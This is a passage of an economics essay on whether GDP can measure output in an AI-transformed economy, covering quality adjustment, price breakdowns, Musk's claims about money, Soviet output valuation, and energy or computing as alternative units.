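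When a sector grows this fast, even the Fisher figure depends heavily on how often statisticians chain the index. If the same change happened evenly over four quarters and they chained the quarters together, the contribution would be about 2 points, even though the starting and ending quantities would be the same. At ordinary growth rates, the frequency of chaining hardly matters, but here it changes the contribution by more than half.

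Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound on extra US growth at 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025, assuming that all the quality improvements pass directly into final output. Headline GDP shows no such increase, partly because official statistics adjust for quality much more cautiously. In those statistics, even falls of 20–30% a year in quality-adjusted prices are outliers, whereas Korinek and McKelvey use 94%. When an AI company's revenue doubles, statisticians record far less than a 27-fold increase in output.

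Most AI output is an input to something else, like the flour a baker buys. If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns, GDP counts the returns but does not count the AI's work separately. A model that is sixteen times better for its price does not produce sixteen times as many returns. It raises real GDP only if the firm produces more or better returns, or does the same work with fewer resources, freeing the rest for others to use.

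The quality adjustment may be too large. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power can be worth less and less to users, so a 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% increase in value. Similarly, by 2018 a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model cost about three quarters less than in 2005, but few people still wanted one. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. Revenue figures, on the other hand, understate AI's value because they leave out what many people gain from using it for free.

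Similar worries about semiconductors and the internet proved justified, but the effects were modest, and Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that mismeasured AI distorts today's headline figures much. They expect AI to differ from those technologies because it could replace workers instead of only helping them. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage rather than with the price of last year's model, and prices might stop falling so fast. The sector's share of spending could grow much larger, which would matter more for GDP growth than very fast growth in the sector's output. An AI sector that took a steady 10% of spending and doubled its output every year would add about 7 percentage points to GDP growth. That is more than the nearly 28-fold increase of 2025 adds in any of the index calculations above except the one at 2024 prices.

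## When prices stop telling us what things are worth

Every version of real GDP weights goods by their prices, so it works only if those prices exist and are informative. People who expect AI to make money values "break down" can mean any of five things: a collapse of the general price level, goods that become free, AI that does paid work for almost nothing, goods that people get outside markets, or prices that have little to do with how much people benefit from the goods. Real GDP is a much better measure in some of these cases than in others.

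### A general fall in prices

Suppose every price and wage in an economy falls by 99%. A $4 coffee now costs 4 cents and a $400,000 house costs $4,000, but a house still costs as much as 100,000 coffees. Only the numeraire, the unit in which people state all other values, has failed. Real GDP doesn't change, because it already adjusts for price changes.

A forecast for 2040 in nominal dollars would be useless after such a fall in prices. Old debts would also be a serious problem, because a homeowner who still owed $300,000 would owe the price of 75 houses. Mass bankruptcies might then shrink output, but real GDP would measure that damage correctly.

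### Free goods

A good's price shows what one more unit is worth to a buyer, which can be far less than the good's total value. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects this gap to widen because abundant digital goods can be immensely beneficial even when their price is near zero.

Suppose a million people each pay $60 a year for a translation service that is worth $200 a year to each of them. If AI makes the service free, nominal GDP falls by $60 million, but the users still get $200 million of benefit a year. The service then has no weight in real GDP, so real GDP would not change if an improvement doubled the benefit or if the service disappeared.

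Researchers can still use the prices of all other goods and count the service's users. They can also ask people in surveys how much they would have to be paid to give up the service.

### Paid work that AI does for almost nothing

A couple in a boundary dispute might pay a lawyer $8,000 for a memo on their rights. A year later, another couple in the same position might get an equally good memo from an AI system for $20.

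| | Lawyer's memo | AI memo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | $8,000 | $20 | −$7,980 |
| Real GDP at the first year's prices, correctly deflated | $8,000 | $8,000 | 0 |
| Real GDP if statisticians treat the $20 as unrelated software | $8,000 | $20 | −$7,980 |

To deflate correctly, statisticians treat the old memo and the new one as the same product. Its price has fallen by 99.75% and the quantity is still one, so real GDP stays the same whichever year's prices they use. If the couple spend the $7,980 they saved on other things, and the lawyer's free hours help to supply them, nominal GDP returns to its original level and real GDP rises by $7,980.

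In practice, statisticians can rarely compare one memo directly with another. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses the term "dark output" for valuable AI work that official statistics miss or distort. Its *AI Dark Output* explains that legal services have no standard unit, so statisticians measure output by dividing lawyers' receipts by a price index. When the simplest documents move to AI, the receipts fall. A survey of the remaining lawyers may even find that the average price has risen, because only the difficult work is left. The statistics then show inflation and falling output, although legal help has become cheaper and no scarcer.

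The problem is old, but it used to be small. The price of a basic will fell from $400 to $150 over thirty years, or about 3% a year. A fall from $150 to 50 cents in a single year would make the problem much larger.

SemiAnalysis goes too far, however, in one of its main examples. A company replaces a $10,000 human resources service by doing the same work itself with $10 of AI, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But a service that one business sells to another is an intermediate input, like the baker's flour. If the company sells $100,000 of final goods before and after the change, GDP stays at $100,000. The service provider's contribution falls by $10,000, the company's own rises by $9,990 and the AI supplier adds $10. If competition later forces the company to cut its prices, nominal GDP falls, but the price index for its products falls too.

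GDP can therefore directly omit output only where cheap AI work replaces a final purchase. The main case is households, and another is government. Statisticians usually value public services at what they cost, so a service that becomes cheaper to provide can be recorded as a smaller one. Much legal, accounting and consulting work is for businesses, and there AI mostly changes which industry the output is attributed to.

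Household production shows how much GDP can leave out even when prices work normally. Cooking, cleaning and childcare count toward GDP when a family hires someone to do them, but not when a family member does them. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate by the UK's Office for National Statistics that household production was worth 63.1% of measured GDP. A couple who produce their own legal memo with a chatbot instead of hiring a lawyer are also moving work out of measured GDP.

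Work that nobody did before AI is harder to value. If the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a company that used to commission ten a year might run a thousand. Each of the other 990 is worth at least $2 to the company but less than $2,000, so their total value is between $1,980 and $1.98 million. Better price data can't narrow that range much, because the company never faced a price in between.

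SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could augment or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in wages, but stresses that this figure measures exposed labour, not unmeasured output. Its evidence comes from companies that say they already use AI for such tasks. It has found no court case in which a firm successfully defended AI work and no insurer that covers the risk, and most of its evidence suggests that AI helps workers rather than replacing them. So there is not yet a good estimate of how much output goes unmeasured.

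### Goods without a market price

Some goods are allocated by command or rationing, or never leave the organisation that makes them. In wartime Britain, a household needed coupons as well as money to buy butter, so the official price did not reflect what people would have paid for more of it. If a company owned mines, chip factories, power stations and robots, and used nearly everything they produced to build more of the same, hardly any of its output would have a market price.

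Statisticians already have to value some output that is never sold. They value software that a company writes for itself at what it cost to make, and they estimate the rent that homeowners would pay for their own homes. Both methods depend on prices from related markets. Estimating the rent on a house is easy when the house next door has a tenant, but much harder if nobody in the country rents. Without such markets, statisticians could still count tonnes, kilowatt-hours and machines, but they would have no obvious way to add them up.

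### Monopoly prices and induced wants

Prices can also exist and be added up without reflecting what they normally do. Ruan gives two ways this could happen with advanced AI. The owner of a scarce input may be able to charge far more than the input costs to supply, and AI systems that recommend and persuade may satisfy wants they helped create.

Monopoly mainly makes price a worse measure of cost. If a drug costs $1 to make and its owner charges $1,000, everyone who buys it still prefers it to anything else they could get for $1,000. The price remains decent evidence of benefit, but it overstates the resources used to make the drug by a factor of 1,000. Similarly, if one company controlled all the capable AI and charged $8,000 for the legal memo, GDP would not change, and the lawyer's income would become the company's profit.

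Induced wants, which sellers create themselves, break the link between price and benefit. For example, an app might make its users anxious about missing messages and then charge them $30 a month for relief. If the app costs about $30 a month per user to run, the price is a fair guide to cost, but it doesn't show whether users are better off. Better deflation can't fix this, because finding out whether people benefit requires direct evidence about how their lives are going.

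### Musk on the end of money

The most prominent claim that money will lose its meaning comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In 2025 he told the podcast *People by WTF* that "money disappears as a concept", as Royle (2025) reported in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*. In July 2026 he told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", according to Techeconomy. Together, his remarks contain four premises.

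1. Robots and AI will provide more goods and services than any human could consume.
2. People want money only in order to buy goods and services.
3. Money is a "database for labor allocation", so people will not need it once machines do the work.
4. Output will grow faster than the money supply, so prices will fall.

The premise about consumption looks false for 2036, even if growth is explosive. Ten years of 30% growth from the start of 2027 would raise US GDP per capita to around $950,000 in 2015 dollars. Many people already have that income and still use money. Two people could also want the same house on the same beach, which conflicts with Musk's vision in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the interview, of a world where "anyone can have anything they can think of". Royle raises the same problem, asking who would get the larger home in the better location.

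People also want money for reasons other than consumption. Mises Wire replies to Musk that people hold money because they can't know what they will need. This is a good reason to expect some store of value to survive, though not necessarily the dollar. Wealth also buys control. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX so that the company keeps to its goal of a colony on Mars. Bellofiore and Vertova, two critical political economists, find it bleakly funny that he predicts the end of money while explaining why wealth still gives command over the future.

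Money allocates more than labour. If no one had to work, people would still have to decide whether to use a hectare of land for houses or solar panels. In washi4's transcript, *Elon Musk a different conversation with Nikhil Kamath*, Musk seems to accept this when he suggests that energy could become the "de facto currency".

The premise about deflation rests on a standard identity,

MV = PY,

where M is the money supply, V is how often each dollar changes hands in a year, P is the price level and Y is real output. If V is constant, money grows by 5% and output grows by 30%, prices fall by about 19%. Musk told an interviewer that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast", according to Fortune (2025), and Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, reports the same argument from June 2026. But central banks can create money as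 fast as they like. The US money supply grew by about a quarter in 2020 alone. Musk's own proposal that governments should "issue people cheques" would be one way to do it.

Deflation would also make money more valuable. If prices fell by 99%, a person with $1,000 in the bank could buy a hundred times as much, and would care more about that money. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* adds that the ratio of total output to total money hides the important changes, which are in relative prices. Digital services may become far cheaper while land in Manhattan does not.

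Musk therefore treats two of the five breakdowns as one. He describes both deflation, a general fall in prices that leaves real GDP intact, and a world of free goods, which would remove much of what people enjoy from GDP. Neither makes money irrelevant as long as something people want is still scarce. A world without money would need another way to allocate the beach houses, and this allocation without markets would be a third breakdown. The investor Vinod Khosla came closer to this point when he answered that money won't matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

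### Where scarcity goes

The usual reply to Musk is that scarcity shifts to other things. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete* says these could include land and location, the attention of sought-after people, status goods, and energy at times of peak demand. Without prices, they would be rationed less openly, through queues, quotas and official decisions. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* also lists exclusive schools and political influence.

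There are early signs of this in the AI industry. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although the world has much more computing power and better chips. As models improve, each hour of computing becomes more valuable. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) gives water as another example, because companies are building many new data centres in places that were already short of it. But these shortages come during a building boom, and some may ease once supply catches up.

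Status and human contact are better candidates for lasting scarcity. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards goods whose value depends on the person who provides them. In experiments described in his *What will be scarce?*, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group could not get it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of work that involved AI.

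Imas also relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to people wanting different things as they get richer. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now, although people eat more. The same could happen to everything that machines can make.

Philip Trammell, whose examples showed how full automation can end in slow GDP growth, doubts that people will spend most of their money on one another. In Patel's interview with him and Imas, he imagines a Mongolian economist in the distant past, who might predict that automation would give people all the yogurt, yurts and horses they want, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell thinks something similar is more likely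 to happen again, but says it could go either way. The experiments found that people will pay more for exclusive things, but they can't settle the question because they didn't test how people would spend an income fourteen times larger.

On both economists' views, money would still have many uses, so the reply to Musk succeeds. But it is a much weaker defense of GDP as a measure of output. If beach houses and other goods in fixed supply took 90% of spending, 30% annual growth in everything else would raise real GDP by only 3% a year.

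### Planning without prices

Economists argued a century ago about whether a society could do without prices. Otto Neurath, an Austrian economist and philosopher, had studied wartime economies, in which governments cared more about tonnes of grain and steel than about profit. In 1919 he led a planning office in revolutionary Bavaria and proposed running a peacetime economy the same way, a method he called calculation in kind. Planners would draw up several complete plans, list the food, housing, working hours and illness that each would bring, and choose between the lists as wholes. Neurath denied that they could make this choice by reducing each plan to a total in money, hours of labour or any other single unit.

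Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, answered in 1920 that this could work for a small farm but not for a modern economy. His example was a new railway that would save some labour and fuel but use up iron, coal and machinery that other projects also need. An entrepreneur can use market prices to compare what the railway saves with what it uses, but a planner without prices has only two lists of quantities in different units and cannot tell whether it is worth building. Mises argued that prices for iron and machinery arise only when owners trade these goods, so a state that owned everything would have no such prices.

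In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning office could find such prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short. Soon afterwards, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method that needs no trading.

A small example shows how it works. A planner has 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity and 100 tonnes of steel. A robot takes 10 megawatt-hours and one tonne, and a server takes 20 megawatt-hours and one tonne. The planner gives a robot 3 points and a server 4. The best plan is 80 robots and 20 servers, which uses up both inputs and scores 320. Let p be the number of points that one more megawatt-hour would add, and q the number that one more tonne of steel would add. Each product's score has to equal the value of what goes into it:

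10p + q = 3 and 20p + q = 4.

This gives p = 0.1 and q = 2, so a tonne of steel is worth 20 megawatt-hours. Economists call such values shadow prices. They make it possible to decide whether a railway is worth the steel it would use, even though nobody has bought or sold anything.

If the planner now decides that a server is worth 5 points, the best plan is still 80 robots and 20 servers, but p becomes 0.2 and q becomes 1, so a tonne of steel is worth only 5 megawatt-hours. Relative values have changed by a factor of four even though the physical economy is identical.

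This answers part of Mises's objection, and AI strengthens the answer, because a capable system could solve such problems for millions of goods. But the system has to be given the points, which come from what people buy in a market or from the planner in a planned economy, as Neurath thought they should. If a few companies or governments ran automated economies internally, a statistician could calculate consistent prices for them, and the resulting GDP would measure how well those economies produced what their owners wanted.

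### Valuing Soviet output

Economists who studied the Soviet Union dealt with this problem for decades, because officials there set prices that often had little to do with cost or scarcity. Abram Bergson, an American economist who had led the Russian division of the US wartime intelligence service, set out to estimate Soviet national income anyway.

Bergson valued goods at adjusted factor cost, which is roughly the cost of the labour and capital used to make them. He subtracted the turnover tax (a sales tax that varied greatly between goods), added back subsidies, and replaced official profits with a charge for the use of capital. Suppose a coat and a machine tool both sell for 100 rubles, but the coat's price includes 60 rubles of tax and the machine tool's factory receives a 30-ruble subsidy for it. They count equally at official prices, but at adjusted factor cost the coat counts for 40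 rubles and the machine tool for 130.

By this method, Soviet output grew by 11.9% a year from 1928 to 1937, compared with the official figure of 16.7%, according to Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*. Over nine years, output would grow 2.8-fold at the lower rate and fourfold at the higher one. Rosefielde traces the gap to the detailed production data that Bergson used in place of the official total, not to the new cost basis. Bergson later attributed the gap mainly to the pricing of new goods, which can inflate growth figures if statisticians keep valuing a product at the high price of its first small batches. Other researchers found that this explained only part of the gap.

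Rosefielde is also sceptical of the adjustment. He argues that removing sales taxes is standard practice everywhere, and that adding a capital charge to decreed prices doesn't show what factories could have produced instead. This criticism is fair, because officials also helped set the wages and material prices that remained. Bergson knew the estimates were rough, but thought uncertain knowledge on such an important subject was better than none.

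The figures seemed at first to refute Mises, because a planned economy was growing faster than he or his allies had thought possible. By the mid-1960s, however, Bergson had concluded that the critics of socialism were closer to the truth than its supporters. Soviet growth came mostly from adding labour and capital, and productivity was low. Bergson also came to give less weight to planners' preferences and more to consumers'. By his estimates, defence rose from 1% of Soviet output in 1928 to 13.8% in 1940, so part of the growth was in things no household would have chosen to buy. An economy in which robots mainly built more robots could have impressive growth of the same kind.

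### Gerschenkron and the choice of price year

Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied Soviet industry for the RAND Corporation, valued Soviet machinery at 1939 American prices instead of ruble prices. He extended the method to oil, with Nimitz, in *A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937* (1952), and to electricity in *A dollar index of Soviet electric-power output* (1954), so that he could add together the output of different branches of heavy industry.

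Gerschenkron tested how much the choice of prices mattered by looking at American machinery, which had real market prices. The first row of the table shows his result. The other rows are later examples from Dikhanov (1999), *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*.

| US output | Growth at the first year's prices | Growth at the last year's prices |
|---|---|---|
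| Machinery, 1899–1939 | 7.1% a year (15-fold) | 1.7% a year (2-fold) |
| Business equipment, 1959–1987 | 26.1% a year (660-fold) | 4.7% a year (3.6-fold) |
| Manufacturing, 1977–1987 | 4.7% a year (1.6-fold) | 1.6% a year (1.2-fold) |

Economists now call this difference the Gerschenkron effect. It also appeared in the example of computing and haircuts. For machinery, it is much larger than the gap between Bergson's estimate and the Soviet government's, even though nobody falsified anything and every price came from a market.

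Averaging the two machinery figures with a Fisher index gives a 5.5-fold increase. Gerschenkron thought "there would be nothing meaningful" in averaging results so far apart. His objection is too strong if tastes are roughly homothetic, because the average then has a clear interpretation. But if transformative AI changes what people buy as much as what they can afford, it is better to follow his advice and accept the difference than to hide it in an average.

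The same effect distorts comparisons between countries. The Soviet statistical office put the country's 1987 output at 58% of the American level, using US prices. Dikhanov estimates that a Fisher index would have put the same output at about 45.5%, and that adjustment implies only about 36% at Soviet prices.

If an automated economy in 2040 had no useful prices, statisticians could value its output at 2025 prices, just as Gerschenkron valued Soviet machines in dollars. They would need honest counts of what the economy produced. Like any calculation at old prices, this would give the high end of the range. It would also leave out anything that did not exist in 2025.

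Bergson's method is harder to reuse. Most of the cost of a Soviet coat or machine was labour, and even Soviet workers had some choice of job, so their wages gave some information about what their work was worth. If robots made nearly everything, including other robots, almost all of the cost would be charges for capital, land and energy. A statistician would have to choose an interest rate and a price for each of them, perhaps without any market prices to use as a guide.

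## Energy, computing power and robots as units of output

Without useful prices, statisticians can still count joules, computations and machines. Energy is the most popular of these units, but people who want it to replace dollars mean three different things. Some would use energy as money and price things in kilowatt-hours. Others think energy gives goods their value. Still others would only use energy consumption to measure the size of an economy. These ideas don't depend on one another. For example, an astronomer can rank civilisations by their energy use without taking a position on how goods should be priced.

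### Energy as money

In *Cartesian Economics* (1921), the chemist Frederick Soddy argued that a community's wealth is its flow of usable energy, nearly all of which comes from sunlight. A railway's driver, manager and shareholders can all claim some credit for making a train go, but it can't move without coal. People can hardly store the flow of energy, because reservoirs leak, food rots and buildings need repair. Soddy regarded money as only a debt that the community owes to whoever holds it, payable from what the community produces.

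Soddy wanted a currency with constant purchasing power, and did not propose using energy as money. He suggested printing more of the currency when an index of average prices fell and withdrawing some when the index rose.

The Technocracy movement, which the engineer Howard Scott led in the United States in the 1930s, wanted to replace money with "energy certificates". Soddy thought his view of wealth had influenced the movement, but in *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1933) he admitted he knew of the certificates only second-hand and did not understand them. The certificates appear in Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course*, a 1934 textbook largely credited to M. King Hubbert, the geologist who later predicted that US oil production would peak.

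*The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) explains the scheme in detail. Engineers would measure all the energy that North America converts, subtract the energy needed to run and expand industry and provide public services, and divide the rest equally among adults over 25. To buy a good, a person would give up units equal to the energy used to make it. In one example, a man with 13,090 units left buys shoes for 23 units. People could not save, lend or give away their certificates, which would expire after a little over a year.

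Prices based on the energy used in production ignore demand. Two identical houses take the same energy to build, so they would cost the same even if one stood on a beach and the other beside a motorway. Fezer partly concedes this by restricting the certificates to societies that have overcome scarcity. The movement's supporters expected scarcity to end soon. The Technocrats Magazine (1933) advertised enough "energy dollars" to give every family the equivalent of $20,000 a year, about eleven times an equal share of GDP for a family of four at the time.

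An energy currency could work if markets set the prices, but it would not help measure output, because a new numeraire leaves relative prices unchanged. A currency redeemable in electricity would also be awkward, because a kilowatt-hour at noon can be worth much less than one in the evening. In Germany, the wholesale price of electricity was below zero for several hundred hours in 2024.

### Energy as the source of value

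Fezer denied that the certificates relied on any theory of value. The ecologist Howard Odum did propose such a theory, which measured each thing by the total sunlight that nature and industry need, directly and indirectly, to make it. He estimated that a joule of coal takes roughly 40,000 joules of sunlight, and a joule of electricity about four times as much.

Robert Costanza, a student of Odum's, tested the idea on the US economy in *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (1980). He calculated each industry's embodied energy, which is the energy it uses directly plus the energy used to make everything it buys. Embodied energy matched the dollar value of output poorly when he counted only industrial inputs. When he also counted the energy that supports workers and government, it was nearly proportional to dollar value across all industries except those that supply energy.

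This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the method produces much of the result. Suppose energy costs $1 a unit. An aluminium works spends 20 cents of each dollar of sales on energy, and a hairdresser spends 2 cents. Both pay the rest to workers, and energy companies pay all their revenue to workers too. If we count only the energy each business buys, a dollar of aluminium contains ten times as much energy as a dollar of haircuts.

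Now let w be the energy embodied in a dollar of wages. Since every dollar spent ends up as wages, a dollar of aluminium embodies 0.20 + w units and a dollar of haircuts 0.02 + w. If workers spend 90% of their wages, half on each good, then

w = 0.9 × (0.11 + w),

so w = 0.99. A dollar of aluminium now embodies 1.19 units and a dollar of haircuts 1.01. The tenfold difference has shrunk to 18%, because the calculation adds the same large amount to every dollar of sales. It would do the same for steel or water, so a near-perfect correlation doesn't show that energy determines value.

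Costanza was right that labour needs food, housing and fuel. But David Huettner had already objected in 1976 that energy accounting agrees with market prices only if energy is the sole scarce input. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who did much to bring thermodynamics into economics, also rejected the energy theory of value. He thought that a thing must contain usable energy and ordered matter to be valuable, but that these are not enough, since poisonous mushrooms contain both.

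An automated economy might come closer to meeting Huettner's condition. If robots do all the work and everything except energy is plentiful, energy is the only input people can't make more of. Under constant returns to scale, and with no interest to pay, each good's price would then equal the cost of the energy embodied in it, whatever people wanted to buy.

Scarcity and interest would still keep prices from being proportional to energy use. Beaches, mineral deposits and legal monopolies would remain scarce for reasons other than energy. Interest rates would probably be high in a fast-growing economy. At 30% a year, a good that needs its energy five years before it is sold costs 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as much as one that needs the same energy on the day of sale. The energy theory therefore fits a fully automated economy better after it has stopped growing than while it is growing explosively.

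### Energy as a gauge of size

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev was looking for a way to classify civilisations that humans might detect by their radio signals. His 1964 scale has three types. Type I uses about 4 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts, and a watt is a joule per second), which was close to humanity's consumption at the time. Type II uses the entire output of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula,

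K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Sagan also moved Type I up to 10,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, which gives K ≈ 0.73. Multiplying energy use by fifty would raise K by only 0.17.

In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris measures energy capture per person, which includes food, fuel and the energy in raw materials. For the most developed western region, he estimates about 4,000 kilocalories per person per day at the end of the ice age, 31,000 in the first-century Roman Empire, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000. The last figure is about 11,000 watts per person. Morris combines energy capture with city size, military power and information technology, so he doesn't treat it as a complete measure of development.

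Energy is a useful gauge of output partly because it is physical, so a joule in ancient Rome is the same as a joule in 2040. Anyone with a meter can measure it without knowing any prices, which would help if companies with their own mines and robots sold almost nothing. All production also uses energy, so a society's claim to have multiplied its output of steel, transport and computing by fifty while using no more energy would need explaining. Officials already use energy to check unreliable accounts. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told American diplomats in 2007 that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he did not trust his province's GDP figures.

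### Musk on mass and energy

Elon Musk, who had previously called energy a possible currency, went further in June 2026 and wrote that "Mass and energy will take the place of dollars", Business Today reported. His post was about AI that runs on a millionth of the Sun's power, with solar panels made on the Moon, and he expected conventional money to lose relevance long before then. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that there would always be a currency, but that physical quantities such as watts and tonnes would measure it, according to Linternaute's *Elon Musk prédit la fin du dollar et de l'euro* (2026). BFM.ru's *Илон Маск* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed.

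Linternaute objects that watts and tonnes don't reflect how useful, scarce or sought-after a good is. This is a good objection to measuring output in energy, but a weak one to using energy as money. Grams of gold don't reflect those things either, yet people used gold as money for centuries because buyers and sellers worked out how many grams each good was worth.

Having two units is a bigger problem. To add tonnes to megawatt-hours, or to accept either as payment, people need an exchange rate between them, and the useful rate depends on what people want to make. In the earlier example of a planner who builds robots and servers, a tonne of steel was worth 20 megawatt-hours or 5, depending only on how much the planner wanted servers, so Musk's two units would still need a price. The fixed rate from physics, E = mc², would not help, because at ten cents a kilowatt-hour it would make a kilogram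 of gravel worth $2.5 billion.

### The same joule buys more light

Lamps show most clearly that an energy measure misses gains in efficiency. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus traced how much light people got from a given amount of energy, from open fires to modern bulbs. He lit an ancient Roman lamp and measured its brightness. The last row of the table adds a later bulb.

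| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Tallow candle, around 1800 | 0.08 |
| Edison's carbon-filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 1992 | 68 |
| Ordinary LED bulb today | about 100 |

A household that replaced its candles with LEDs and kept its rooms equally bright would use about 1/1,300 as much energy for lighting. Output measured in joules would fall almost to zero, even though the household had just as much light. In practice, people chose to have far more light. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimate that the average person in Britain used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, while lamps became about a thousand times as efficient, so energy use for lighting rose only six- or sevenfold per person.

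Nordhaus meant this as a criticism of GDP. He found that conventional price indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, so real GDP had also missed most of the gain. But statisticians can correct a price index by pricing lumens instead of lamps. To correct an energy measure, they would have to weight joules by how much they do for people, which would again require prices or something like them.

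AI makes this problem larger. In *Tokenomy of Tomorrow*, Liu suggests that tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, could become a currency anchored to energy. He would judge an economy's efficiency by how many computations it gets from each joule. If chips doubled that number every two and a half years, a data centre in 2040 would do 64 times as much computing as today's with the same electricity, but an energy measure would record no growth.

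Energy use and GDP have already diverged. The United States uses slightly less energy than in 2000, although its real GDP is about 65% larger. Energy use per person has fallen by about a fifth, so on Morris's measure alone the country would have become less developed. Part of that fall occurred because Americans now import more goods whose production uses energy in other countries. Imports can't explain the weaker but similar trend for the world as a whole, where output has roughly doubled since 2000 while energy use has risen by about half.

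### Why a joule of heat is worth less than a joule of electricity

Joules also differ in what they can do. An electric motor can turn nearly all of its electricity into motion. For heat, the laws of thermodynamics set a limit on the share that any engine can turn into work:

1 − T₀/T.

The share of heat that can be turned into work is at most 1 − T₀/T, where T is the temperature of the heat and T₀ that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. For water at 60 °C on a 15 °C day, the limit is 1 − 288/333, or about 14%, so a kilowatt-hour of hot water can do at most about a seventh of the work of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Soddy made a similar point in 1921, when he insisted that the availability of energy, rather than the total amount, matters for wealth.

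The way statisticians count energy affects the totals when an economy changes its sources of power. A coal plant burns about 2.5 joules of coal for each joule of electricity. If solar panels replace it and statisticians count only the electricity, recorded energy use falls by 60%, even though the electricity supply is unchanged. Some agencies avoid this by counting the fuel that a plant would have burned to produce the same electricity. Such differences in method are the main reason estimates of current world energy use range from about 19 to 21 terawatts. The choice of method could matter far more by 2040, when solar power may supply much more of the total.

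Statisticians could count only the energy that can do work, which engineers call exergy. This would put heat and electricity on a common scale, but it would still miss that lamps have become more efficient, because an LED gives more light than an old filament bulb from the same amount of electricity.

### A thousand terawatts

World energy use of 20 terawatts comes to about 2,400 watts for each of 8.2 billion people, roughly the power of an electric kettle that never switches off. If energy use grew by 30% a year for 15 years, it would reach

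20 × 1.3¹⁵ ≈ 1,020 terawatts.

With 9.2 billion people in 2040, that would be about 111,000 watts each.

Almost all energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface measures about 510 trillion square metres, so today's energy use releases 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible for the climate as a whole. Using a thousand terawatts would release about 2 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 more watts per square metre, which eventually warms the planet by 3 °C on the usual central estimate. The heat from using a thousand terawatts would therefore eventually cause about 1.5 °C of warming, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

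That would be a serious problem, but it would not stop the economy from reaching this level by 2040. Another ten years of 30% growth would bring the heat to 28 watts per square metre by 2050, about seven times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. By 2058, human energy use would equal all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Energy use on this planet can therefore grow by 30% a year for perhaps twenty years from now, but not for forty.

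Fusion and fission add new heat, whereas solar panels mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would need to cover around 25 million square kilometres, about the area of North America, to supply a thousand terawatts. The panels installed worldwide in 2024 produce about 0.1 terawatts on average. If annual installations grew by 30% a year, the panels installed in 2040 alone would produce 236 terawatts, nearly twelve times what the world uses now.

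Musk's plan avoids the heat by moving industry into space. A millionth of the Sun's power is about 380 million terawatts, or some 19 million times current energy use. Reaching that level would take 64 years at 30% annual growth. Musk also told Isaacson that the economy could become a million times larger than today's. If that economy used as much energy per unit of output as the present one, it would release about 160 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, so it could only exist off the planet.

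None of this sets the same limit on GDP. The table assumes world output grows 30% a year for 15 years and varies how fast energy use per unit of output falls.

| Yearly fall in energy per unit of output | World energy use in 2040 | Heat per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,020 terawatts | 2.0 watts |
| 1.5%, close to the recent average | 820 terawatts | 1.6 watts |
| 10% | 210 terawatts | 0.4 watts |
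| 20% | 36 terawatts | 0.07 watts |

In the last row, output grows fiftyfold while energy use less than doubles. That could happen if most of the growth consisted of medicine, software and better design, but not if most of it consisted of robots, steel and buildings, which is what people who expect a robot-driven explosion in output usually describe. Energy is therefore a useful check on a forecast. Someone who predicts fifty times today's output by 2040 should be able to explain either where several hundred terawatts would come from or which goods would grow without them.

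### Computing power

If AI does most of the work, its computing power may seem a more natural unit than its energy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, gives this idea a theoretical basis. He models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. People and computers can both do a task, so the amount done is

X = L + Q/α.

L is the human labour used in the task, Q is the computing power used in it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour.

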